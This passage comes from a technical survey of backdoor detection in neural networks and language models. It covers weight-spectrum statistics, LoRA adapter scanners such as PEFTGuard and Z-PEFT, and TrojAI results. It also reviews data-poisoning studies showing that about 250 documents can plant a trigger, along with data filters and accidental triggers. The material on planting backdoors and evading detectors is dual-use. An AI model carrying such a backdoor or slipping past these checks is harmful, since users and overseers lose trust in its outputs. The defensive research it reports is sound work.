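The simplest summaries treat a layer's weights as a plain list and record the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. Others describe what the weight matrix does to its input. Multiplying by a matrix stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are those amounts. For example, the matrix

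$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Suppose that training in a backdoor adds 3 to every weight. The new matrix, with 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, stretches (1, 1) ninefold and still leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are 9 and 1, and the statistics change as follows:

| Statistic | Definition | Before | After |
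|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 3.16 | 9.06 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σpᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The stable rank is 1 when a matrix stretches inputs in only one direction, and it rises as the singular values become more equal. The norm shows that the weights have grown, and the other three statistics show that the growth was in a single direction.

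The example exaggerates the effect, but there is reason to expect a smaller one. In *Z-PEFT*, a study of backdoored fine-tuning add-ons, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) argue that a backdoor has to override the model's existing behaviour and usually learns to do so from a few influential examples. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to make less drastic changes, but it changes the same statistics, so the classifier needs examples of both backdoored and ordinary fine-tuning.

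Convolutional layers in image models store weights in four-dimensional arrays, which the inspector has to flatten into matrices before computing singular values. Different ways of flattening an array give different singular values but don't change the simple statistics.

### Neurons in a different order

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change a network's outputs. So two models trained from different random starting weights may have similar neurons in different positions, and an attacker can also shuffle neurons on purpose. If someone swaps the rows of *W*, a classifier that reads the weights in order receives (1, 2, 2, 1) instead of (2, 1, 1, 2) and treats the network as a different model.

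The swap leaves the singular values at 3 and 1, so it does not affect a classifier that uses only such statistics. Sorting the weights also removes the effect of the swap, giving (1, 1, 2, 2) in both cases, but it discards the position of each weight. A matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) gives the same sorted list, although it has only one nonzero singular value.

Reese and colleagues report a test of sorting with a simple detector that applies logistic regression to the weights themselves. Because a model has too many weights to use them all, the detector keeps the 25 arrays that best separate the training models, and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. The table shows its AUC on seven groups of image models:

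| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, 10 kinds of object | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, 100 kinds of object | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI round 11 | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI round 11 | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
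| Vision transformer, TrojAI round 11 | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped when the models started from random weights and hurt when they started from pre-trained ones. Fine-tuning a shared pre-trained model mostly leaves each neuron in its place, so sorting destroys the information in the neurons' positions. An inspector should therefore sort only when the models have no common starting point.

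The SRI International team instead built classifiers that give the same answer whatever the order of their inputs. For a list of *N* numbers, an order-independent formula with terms up to the second power has to take the form

$$f(x) = a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

This formula has four parameters to learn, however long the list, while an unrestricted one has *N*² + *N* + 1. The team's networks apply similar sums to the rows and columns of weight matrices. In a TrojAI round on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files, a version that used the raw weights had an AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for one that used histograms of the weights and singular values. The team tried the raw-weight version only in that round. It needed so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would not fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Reese and colleagues say these order-independent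 detectors often fell short of the best results.

### Results in TrojAI

The team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) ran a pipeline based on weight statistics and singular values in seven consecutive rounds. The running time in the table is the total for all the models in the round:

| Round | Task | AUC | Cross-entropy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
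| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Most rounds took minutes because the pipeline never ran the models. Round 13 took far longer because the team extracted many more features and calculated singular values for many arrays.

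The pipeline did well on two malware rounds and poorly on the third, so success on one collection of models does not guarantee success on another, even for the same task. Its cross-entropy in round 18 was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

The logistic-regression detector also did poorly on object detection. In round 13, all seven versions had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing, while the best detector from another team reached 0.93. So the backdoors were detectable, but these summaries of the weights left out most of the evidence.

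### Larger models and fewer examples

Reese and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same dataset with the same type of trigger and found that detection was less accurate for larger models. In a small model, a few weights have to change a lot to create a backdoor, and those changes stand out. A large model can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes, each within the normal variation between models. Task difficulty also matters, because a network that needs all its capacity for its main task has little room for a backdoor that leaves performance intact, while a large network with an easy task has many unused parameters.

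They warn that the comparison is confounded. Backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others of the same size. Larger models also produce more summary numbers, so the classifier needs more example models to learn which numbers matter.

Suppose an inspector has six clean and six backdoored models for training a classifier. TrojAI supplied only twelve models in its first round on large language models. A statistic unrelated to backdoors has a 2 in 924 chance of ranking all six backdoored models above, or all six below, the clean ones. An inspector who calculates 10,000 such statistics can expect about 22 of them to separate the two groups perfectly by luck. A classifier trained on those 22 would classify the twelve models perfectly but fail on new ones.

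Fewer examples can be enough when the models are small and similar. With sorted weights, the logistic-regression detector needed only 20 training models to exceed an AUC of 0.95 on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. It also worked when the training and test models had different triggers, with an AUC of up to 0.99.

### Checking fine-tuning add-ons

Many people adapt a large language model by training a small add-on, or adapter, and leaving the original weights alone. The commonest type, LoRA, replaces the change to a weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices:

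$$\Delta W = BA$$

When Δ*W* has 4,096 rows and columns, then *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, where *r* is the adapter's rank. At rank 8, the adapter stores about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Users share adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can upload a backdoored one.

An adapter suits weight analysis because it contains only the change from fine-tuning, so the inspector doesn't need a reference model to subtract. Example adapters also take much less compute to train than example models. But checking the adapter can't reveal a backdoor in the base model.

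*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) released PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Its detector calculates Δ*W* for two matrices in each attention layer, stacks the results, and gives them to a neural network that classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the stack contains about a billion numbers.

PEFTGuard classified at least 98% of adapters correctly on each attack and base model it had trained on. In one test, it reached 97% accuracy after training on 100 labelled adapters and 100% after training on 200. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier, trained on a new set of adapters.

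Detecting an attack that was absent from the training adapters is harder. Sun and colleagues tested four attacks on news classifiers, whose triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. When PEFTGuard was trained on one attack and tested on another, its AUC averaged 0.82, but its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations. It often scored backdoored adapters higher than clean ones, but its threshold for separating them was in the wrong place. Training on three attacks together, with a method that groups adapters by class and averages three classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth attack to between 90% and 95%.

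Pitzalis and colleagues gave their classifier less detail to help it detect new attacks, so that it could not learn the quirks of particular ones. Their detector, Z-PEFT, summarises the change to each attention head with 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values and eight statistics such as the norm, stable rank, concentration and spectral entropy. This reduces the billion numbers to about 49,000. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter.

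Z-PEFT never has to build the full Δ*W*. It factors *B* into *Q*_b*R*_b and the transpose of *A* into *Q*_a*R*_a, where the *Q* matrices only rotate their inputs and so don't affect the singular values. What remains is

$$\text{singular values of } BA = \text{singular values of } R_b R_a^{\top}$$

and the matrix on the right has only as many rows and columns as the adapter's rank.

The next table gives the AUC on each attack when the detector had trained on the other three. It includes a detector from *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which uses five statistics from a single layer:

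| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, tested by Pitzalis and colleagues | PEFTGuard with averaging, tested by Sun and colleagues | Single-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Rare word | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Biblical style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that Z-PEFT is the best of the three detectors on unseen attacks. But they stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, when it had made almost three passes through the data, and did not use the averaging method. PEFTGuard with averaging has a slightly higher mean AUC than Z-PEFT, 0.96 against 0.94, although the two teams ran their tests separately. Z-PEFT's clearer advantage is its training time of 31 minutes.

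Z-PEFT also failed on some unfamiliar adapters. Its AUC was only 0.64 on an attack that uses the odd word "SolidGoldMagikarp" to draw out toxic replies, although its training had included another attack with the same goal. Both detectors failed on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. PEFTGuard, trained only on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUC of 0 on AdaLoRA, so it scored every clean adapter above every backdoored one. Z-PEFT, trained on four other types, had an AUC of 0.26. Both worked well once their training included AdaLoRA, so the weights can hold evidence of a backdoor that a detector misses on an unfamiliar type of adapter.

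The accuracy figures for Z-PEFT need correcting because Pitzalis and colleagues set its threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real inspector would not know. They also didn't test the method against an attacker who tries to make an adapter's singular values look normal.

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against an attacker who could train a copy of the detector and adjust an adapter's weights until the copy accepted it. They conclude that an attacker loses too much performance by evading detection, but their figures are less reassuring. At one setting, 65% of the altered adapters escaped detection. Their accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%, and the attack success rate fell only from nearly 100% to 79% on average. At a stronger setting, every adapter escaped, but the attack success rate fell to 46%.

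### Looking only at the last layer

For image classifiers, an inspector may need to examine only the layer that turns the network's internal features into a choice of class. This layer gives each class *i* a score

$$z_i = w_i \cdot f(x) + b_i$$

where *f*(*x*) is the list of features for the image *x*, *w*ᵢ is the class's list of weights and *b*ᵢ is a constant called the bias. The class with the highest score wins.

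Poisoned training examples push the weights of the attacker's class *t* in a predictable direction. For a poisoned image *x̂*, the gradient of the training loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\, f(\hat x)$$

where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gives to class *t*. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so as long as *p*ₜ is below 1, each poisoned image adds a positive multiple of its features to *w*ₜ. In many networks these features are never negative, so the weights of the attacker's class grow.

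A team at the University of California, San Diego, used this in TrojAI. They added up each class's weights and tested whether the largest total was an outlier with Dixon's *Q*:

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}$$

If four classes have totals of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0, *Q* is 2.7 / 3.0, or 0.9, which suggests that the fourth class is the attacker's target. The normal variation between totals depends on the architecture and dataset, so it helps to set the threshold for *Q* using known clean and backdoored models.

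Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that the sum of the weights does not always reveal a backdoor. In some backdoored models the bias of the target class grew instead, and in others only the shape of the distribution changed, with a thicker tail or a higher upper quartile. Their detector, DFBScanner, combines several such measures for each class and compares the result with the pattern expected of a clean model. It detected 97.2% of more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, with a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor.

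*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, a closely related method that runs only the network's last layer, or "head". It sends random lists of numbers into the head in place of real image features. A clean head should spread these inputs fairly evenly across the classes, while a backdoored one should assign too many to the attacker's class.

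Suppose a classification head has two features and two classes, with weights (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. If both features are random numbers between 0 and 1, each class wins half the time. If a backdoor changes B's weights to (0.5, 1), B wins whenever the second feature is more than half the first, which happens 75% of the time. This imbalance makes B suspicious, and an inspector can find it without images, a trigger or gradients.

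The random numbers have to resemble the features that the head normally receives. HTell first runs a few images of pure noise through the network to measure the range of the features. If the features are never negative, it draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it uses a normal distribution centred on zero and wide enough to cover the observed range.

HTell detected 99.0% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of more than 700 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The tests covered 14 architectures and 21 kinds of attack, some of which edit the weights directly. By contrast, Neural Cleanse can take more than eight days on a model with 250 classes.

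Overlapping groups of researchers developed HTell and DFBScanner and tested each on a benchmark they had built themselves. Both benchmarks consisted of image classifiers, where the attacker wants the model to output a particular label. A chat model that responds to a trigger with insecure code has no single target class in its last layer, so its next-token scores may not favour any one token.

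## Finding poisoned examples in the training data

A developer or auditor with access to the training data can search it for poisoned examples. The search is harder when an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples.

### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in an Anthropic experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger string and then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. A successful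 backdoor would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Big)$$

Souly and colleagues tested whether a trigger made models write gibberish, which has a very high perplexity. They compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

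The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other settings. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Changing the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% made little difference when the models had seen the same number of poisoned examples. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

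A rule that allows a fixed percentage of bad data therefore becomes looser as models and their training sets grow. A limit of 0.1% would allow about 7,000 documents of this length in the smallest model's data, or 29 times as many as the attack needed. In the largest model's data it would allow about 155,000, or 620 times as many. Spot checks don't help much either. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model was trained on about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million was poisoned, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

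Percentage limits make more sense for protecting a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here the damage depends on the share of poisoned examples. But *C* and *a* both changed with model size and training length, so a percentage that is harmless for one model may harm another.

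### Later tests of the constant number

Later researchers have mostly confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data for any one backdoor, but the number needed varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) report that tens of examples are enough in fine-tuning. In 161 fine-tuning runs, Pallakonda and colleagues needed far more to plant their credential-stealing backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of software agents and then trained the agents further on clean data, a step Souly and colleagues had left out.

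| Study | Target behaviour | Poisoned examples needed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Writing gibberish | 250 were enough and 100 were too few | 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Answering "Sure" | About 50, with 1,000 to 10,000 training examples | 1 and 8 billion |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Backdoor in a fine-tuning add-on | 23 in the smaller model, 15 or fewer in the larger | 1.5 and 7 billion |
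| Pallakonda and colleagues | Uploading credentials | None worked below 750; most worked from about 1,000 | 4 billion |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's command | 250 never worked; 2,500 worked on at most 1.4% of prompts | 600 million to 4 billion |

In some of Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, yet the backdoor still worked only with about 750 or more. Without enough clean data, the model also misbehaved on ordinary prompts, which makes the backdoor easy to notice.

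Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, so their percentages overstate how often a single attempt works. In one run, 50,000 poisoned documents worked on 21% of prompts in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. In another, the same number worked on only 0.8% of prompts in a model with 4 billion parameters and two and a half times as much training data. These are single runs, and the researchers attribute some odd results to chance, but the two results don't fit very well with the idea that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents. When models of every size were trained on the same amount of data, with 0.1% of it poisoned, the larger ones were more vulnerable.

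The number needed also determines how good a filter has to be. If a backdoor needs *k* poisoned examples and the attacker plants *n*, the filter has to catch a share greater than

$$1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

To stop a backdoor that needs 250 poisoned examples, a filter has to catch more than half of the poison if the attacker plants 500 examples, and more than 97.5% if the attacker plants 10,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all of the poison.

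### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Many filters look for examples that differ from others with the same label. Two such methods are spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues, 2018) and activation clustering (Chen and colleagues, 2019), which *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Both suit classifiers, where every training example has a label.

Spectral signatures starts by training a model on all the data, poison included. For each label, the inspector records the model's internal representation *r*(*x*) of every example and subtracts the average *r̄*. The next step is to find the top singular vector *v*, the direction in which these representations vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

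$$\text{score}(x) = \big((r(x) - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The inspector removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model on the rest.

Suppose that ten training images have the label "speed limit", and two of them are really stop signs with yellow squares. Each representation has two numbers, with an average of (3, 5):

| Images | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
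|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | (2, 4) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 clean | (2, 6) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 poisoned | (7, 4) | (4, −1) | 16 |
| 1 poisoned | (7, 6) | (4, 1) | 16 |

The first number has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 1, so *v* is (1, 0) and the poisoned images stand out. The inspector doesn't know how many images are poisoned, so they usually remove one and a half times the expected number. Here they remove three images, one of which is clean.

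The method fails if there is too little poison. If a share ε of the images is poisoned and lies a distance *g* from the rest, the poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)*g*² along the direction separating the two groups. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4. If only 1% of the images were poisoned, the added variance would be about 0.25, less than the ordinary variance of 1. The top direction would then be (0, 1), and every image would get the same score.

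Activation clustering also works one label at a time. The inspector records the activations, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups. In the example, the groups would contain eight and two images, and the smaller group would be suspicious. But the procedure always produces two groups, even when the data is clean, so a label that covers two natural kinds of picture, such as daytime and night-time road signs, could look poisoned.

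### Filtering language-model data

Text for training language models has no labels to sort it by, and there is far more of it. TrojAI offers little guidance here because finding poisoned data in a corpus was outside its scope, according to Reese and colleagues.

Developers already remove most of the web text they collect, using filters for language, length, repetition and quality. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether these filters remove planted text. They replaced the comments on stored copies of web pages with planted ones and ran the pages through the filters for an open dataset called Dolma 3. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, so the filters were only slightly more likely to remove pages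 with planted text.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments, treating pages that anyone can post on as riskier, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find new comments.

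Perplexity filters discard text that a language model finds unusually improbable. The gibberish that Souly and colleagues used should be easy to catch this way, but fluent poison is harder to catch. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) reports that poisoned examples had a lower average perplexity than clean ones, so the filter would discard clean examples first.

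Poison that consists of a topic is hard to spot even for a language model that reads each example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on such poison. It reports the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags):

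$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 of 0.378 and missed more than half of them.

Zhao and colleagues had much better results on fine-tuning data with GradSentry, which scores each example separately. It computes the example's gradient, the change the example would make to the model's final output layer, and takes the 16 largest singular values. The score measures how evenly spread these values are, using spectral entropy, the statistic used in weight analysis, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two singular values of 9 and 1 give a score of 0.47, while 5 and 5 give 1. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher. Their explanation is that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one also has to teach it a link between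 trigger and response. GradSentry flags examples that score above a threshold, which it sets at the dip between the two peaks in the dataset's scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

They tested it on question-answering data with 10% poison, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, four datasets and four kinds of trigger. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations. The table shows the results on one dataset, WebQA, with the clean data lost worked out from the published recall and F1:

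| Filter | Poison caught | F1 | Clean data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 0.70–0.73 | About 7–10% |
| CUBE, which clusters internal representations | 100% | 0.49–0.53 | About a fifth |
| GraCeFul, which clusters gradients | 89–90% | 0.94–0.95 | Almost none |

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so a million examples would take 6 to 14 hours. Every attack in the test aimed to make the model output a line telling the user to click on a malicious link, so the results don't show whether GradSentry would catch poison that teaches a model to write insecure code.

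A filter called *TraceGuard* (2026) did nearly as well on data that combines pictures and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average and flagged 5.4% of the clean data. The best of the earlier filters in the comparison caught 46.9% and flagged 23.0%. At worst, TraceGuard caught 90.0% of the poison on one dataset and flagged 16.2% of the clean data on another.

Even at these rates, a filter could not single out the poisoned documents in a web-sized dataset. Suppose a filter that matched TraceGuard's average rates scanned 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. It would flag 246 poisoned documents and 14 million clean ones. A developer could reasonably discard them all, and the four remaining poisoned documents would probably be too few to plant a backdoor. But an inspector could not tell from the flagged documents whether anyone had poisoned the data,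 because only one in 57,000 of them would be poisoned.

Searching the training data for a trigger can also fail because the trigger may not be there. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned to respond to a trigger that never appeared in its training data.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Finding poisoned examples is much easier if the inspector already knows the trigger or the target behaviour, and text that the model leaks can reveal both. The simplest approach is to search the data for either one as a string. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, every poisoned document contained the attacker's web address, so searching for it would have found them all. Searching for the trigger alone would have worked less well when the trigger was an ordinary file path, because such paths can also appear in clean documents.

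If no string identifies the poisoned examples, the inspector can sort the training data into clusters of similar examples and test which cluster the backdoor depends on. The inspector uses unlearning to make a copy of the model forget one cluster, for example by training it to do worse on those examples, and then tries the trigger again. If the backdoor still works, the inspector rules out that cluster and moves on to the next. If it stops working, the inspector can split that cluster into smaller ones and repeat the test.

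A near-constant threshold causes a problem for this method. Suppose the data contains 500 poisoned documents in two clusters of 250, and 250 are enough for the backdoor. If the model forgets only one cluster, the backdoor still works, so the inspector would clear both. The inspector can avoid this mistake by making the model forget the clusters one after another, without restoring any, because the backdoor fails once both are gone.

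Influence estimates give each training example *z* a score for its contribution to a bad output *b*, without any retraining:

$$\text{influence}(z) = \nabla L(b)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the training loss, and *H* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. If *H* is left out, the score is the dot product of two gradients. Suppose the gradient for the bad output is (2, 0). A training example with gradient (3, 1) scores 6, so learning from it made the bad output more likely. One with gradient (0, 4) scores 0, so learning from it had no effect on that output. For a model with billions of weights, *H* is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

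Influence estimates can also miss redundant poison. Removing one of 500 poisoned documents would hardly change the model if the other 499 are enough to cause the same behavior, so an accurate estimate for each document would be close to zero. The inspector therefore also needs to estimate the influence of groups of examples.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples and see whether the backdoor disappears. Zhao and colleagues did this for their filters. Without filtering, the attack success rate was between 50% and 99.5%. After GradSentry removed the suspicious examples, it was 0% in all 16 combinations. It was also 0% on WebQA after filtering with GraCeFul, even though GraCeFul missed about one in nine poisoned examples. The remaining ones were too few to plant the backdoor. A successful retraining test doesn't mean the inspector has found all the poison,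 or that every removed example was poisoned. The test is practical for fine-tuning but very expensive for a model trained from scratch.

### Testing whether a model learned from a suspect dataset

An inspector who knows that a public dataset contains poison can use membership inference to test whether a particular model was trained on individual poisoned examples. Models usually assign higher probabilities, and therefore lower losses, to text they were trained on, so the inspector compares the suspect model's loss on an example with the losses of reference models that were not trained on it. If the suspect's loss is 1.2 and the reference models average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the suspect's loss is four standard deviations below the average.

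How strong this evidence is depends on the number of reference models. Suppose the suspect has a lower loss than all *m* of them. If it never saw the example and its developers trained it in the same way as the others, this happens by chance with probability

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean reference models for their mystery-shopping test, which gives a false positive rate of about 7%. A rate of one in 1,000 would take 999 reference models, which would be unaffordable for a large language model. An inspector can claim a lower rate by assuming that the losses follow a normal distribution, but a few models aren't enough to check that assumption for extreme values. The comparison is also less reliable if the suspect model's developers used a different training method or different data.

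The publisher of a dataset can avoid using reference models by writing 1,000 similar invented sentences before release and including only one of them, picked at random. A model that never saw the dataset has a one in 1,000 chance of giving that sentence the highest probability of the 1,000. The false positive rate is therefore known exactly, but the test can miss a model that trained on the dataset without memorising the sentence.

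Dataset inference combines the evidence from many examples. Berta and colleagues describe a version that Maini and colleagues developed to detect stolen classifiers. It measures how far a set of examples lies from the boundary where the model would change its answer. Li and colleagues later showed that this method wrongly flags a model as stolen if the model was trained on different data from the same distribution. The same error could occur if two collections of web text overlap or come from similar sites. To detect training on a poisoned dataset, it is therefore better to test the poisoned examples, because other collections are less likely to contain them.

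Proofs of training data need the developer's cooperation. The developer records a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset before training, saves copies of the weights during training, and gives the inspector the data and code. The inspector reruns some stretches of the training run and checks whether the resulting weights match the saved ones. If a developer secretly used other data in one of 1,000 stretches, rerunning 50 at random has only a 5% chance of including that stretch.

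The match can't be exact, either, because parallel processing and rounding errors make honest runs differ. The inspector has to allow for some difference, and a few poisoned documents might change the weights by less than that. Berta and colleagues warn that a dishonest company could use this allowance to poison the model. The test also has no standard false positive rate, because the normal difference between honest runs depends on the hardware and software. Even an exact match would show only that the developer used the stated data, which may itself contain poison.

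## False alarms from accidental triggers and jailbreaks

Clean training data can also give a model a trigger. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass and then label a dog on a lawn as a cow. Reese and colleagues use cows and grassy backgrounds as an example of a natural Trojan, a trigger-like weakness that a model learns by accident. Anyone who discovers the weakness can exploit it, and a detector may flag the model even though nobody tampered with it.

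Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models for accidental triggers of the kinds used in 20 published backdoor attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to a film review changed one model's classification of 90% of the test reviews. In an image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 94% of 50,000 images to be assigned to the same wrong class. The planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6%. Trigger inversion looks for small patches with high success rates, so finding one doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor.

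Not every accidental trigger causes a false alarm. Existing scanners, which were designed to find planted triggers, found at most 65 of the 315 accidental ones.

### Clean models that TrojAI's detectors misjudged

TrojAI's evaluators looked for accidental triggers that might explain the false alarms. In each of the first twelve rounds, they took every team's best detector and selected the clean models that at least half of these detectors flagged as backdoored. This gave 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and no more than 3% in the other three.

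The misclassified clean models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In round 5, half of them were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets in that round. But neither pattern held in every round, and the detectors correctly classified many clean models with the same settings. The detectors may also have performed poorly on models trained on unfamiliar data, so a misclassified model doesn't necessarily have an accidental trigger.

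The evaluators then searched directly for accidental triggers in round 11, which used traffic-sign classifiers. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in the background, to make each model misclassify images. The smallest patches on the sign resembled the planted triggers. On average, the patches worked about as well on clean models as on backdoored ones. However, only backdoored models had small patches on the sign that worked more than 80% of the time, and in many of these cases the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Among the successful patches optimised for images of a class that also had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong class as the trigger.

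Apart from these rediscoveries, no small patch on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that accidental triggers did not distort TrojAI's scores. But round 11 had only one misjudged clean model out of 108, so it is weak evidence about false alarms in other rounds. The patch that Tao and colleagues found also shows that accidental triggers can be much stronger in other models.

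An accidental trigger can also be an ordinary circumstance, such as the time of day. To find these, the evaluators compared a model's error rates on one class of image, *y*, under two conditions, *z* and *z*′:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{error}\mid Z=z,\,Y=y) - P(\text{error}\mid Z=z',\,Y=y)$$

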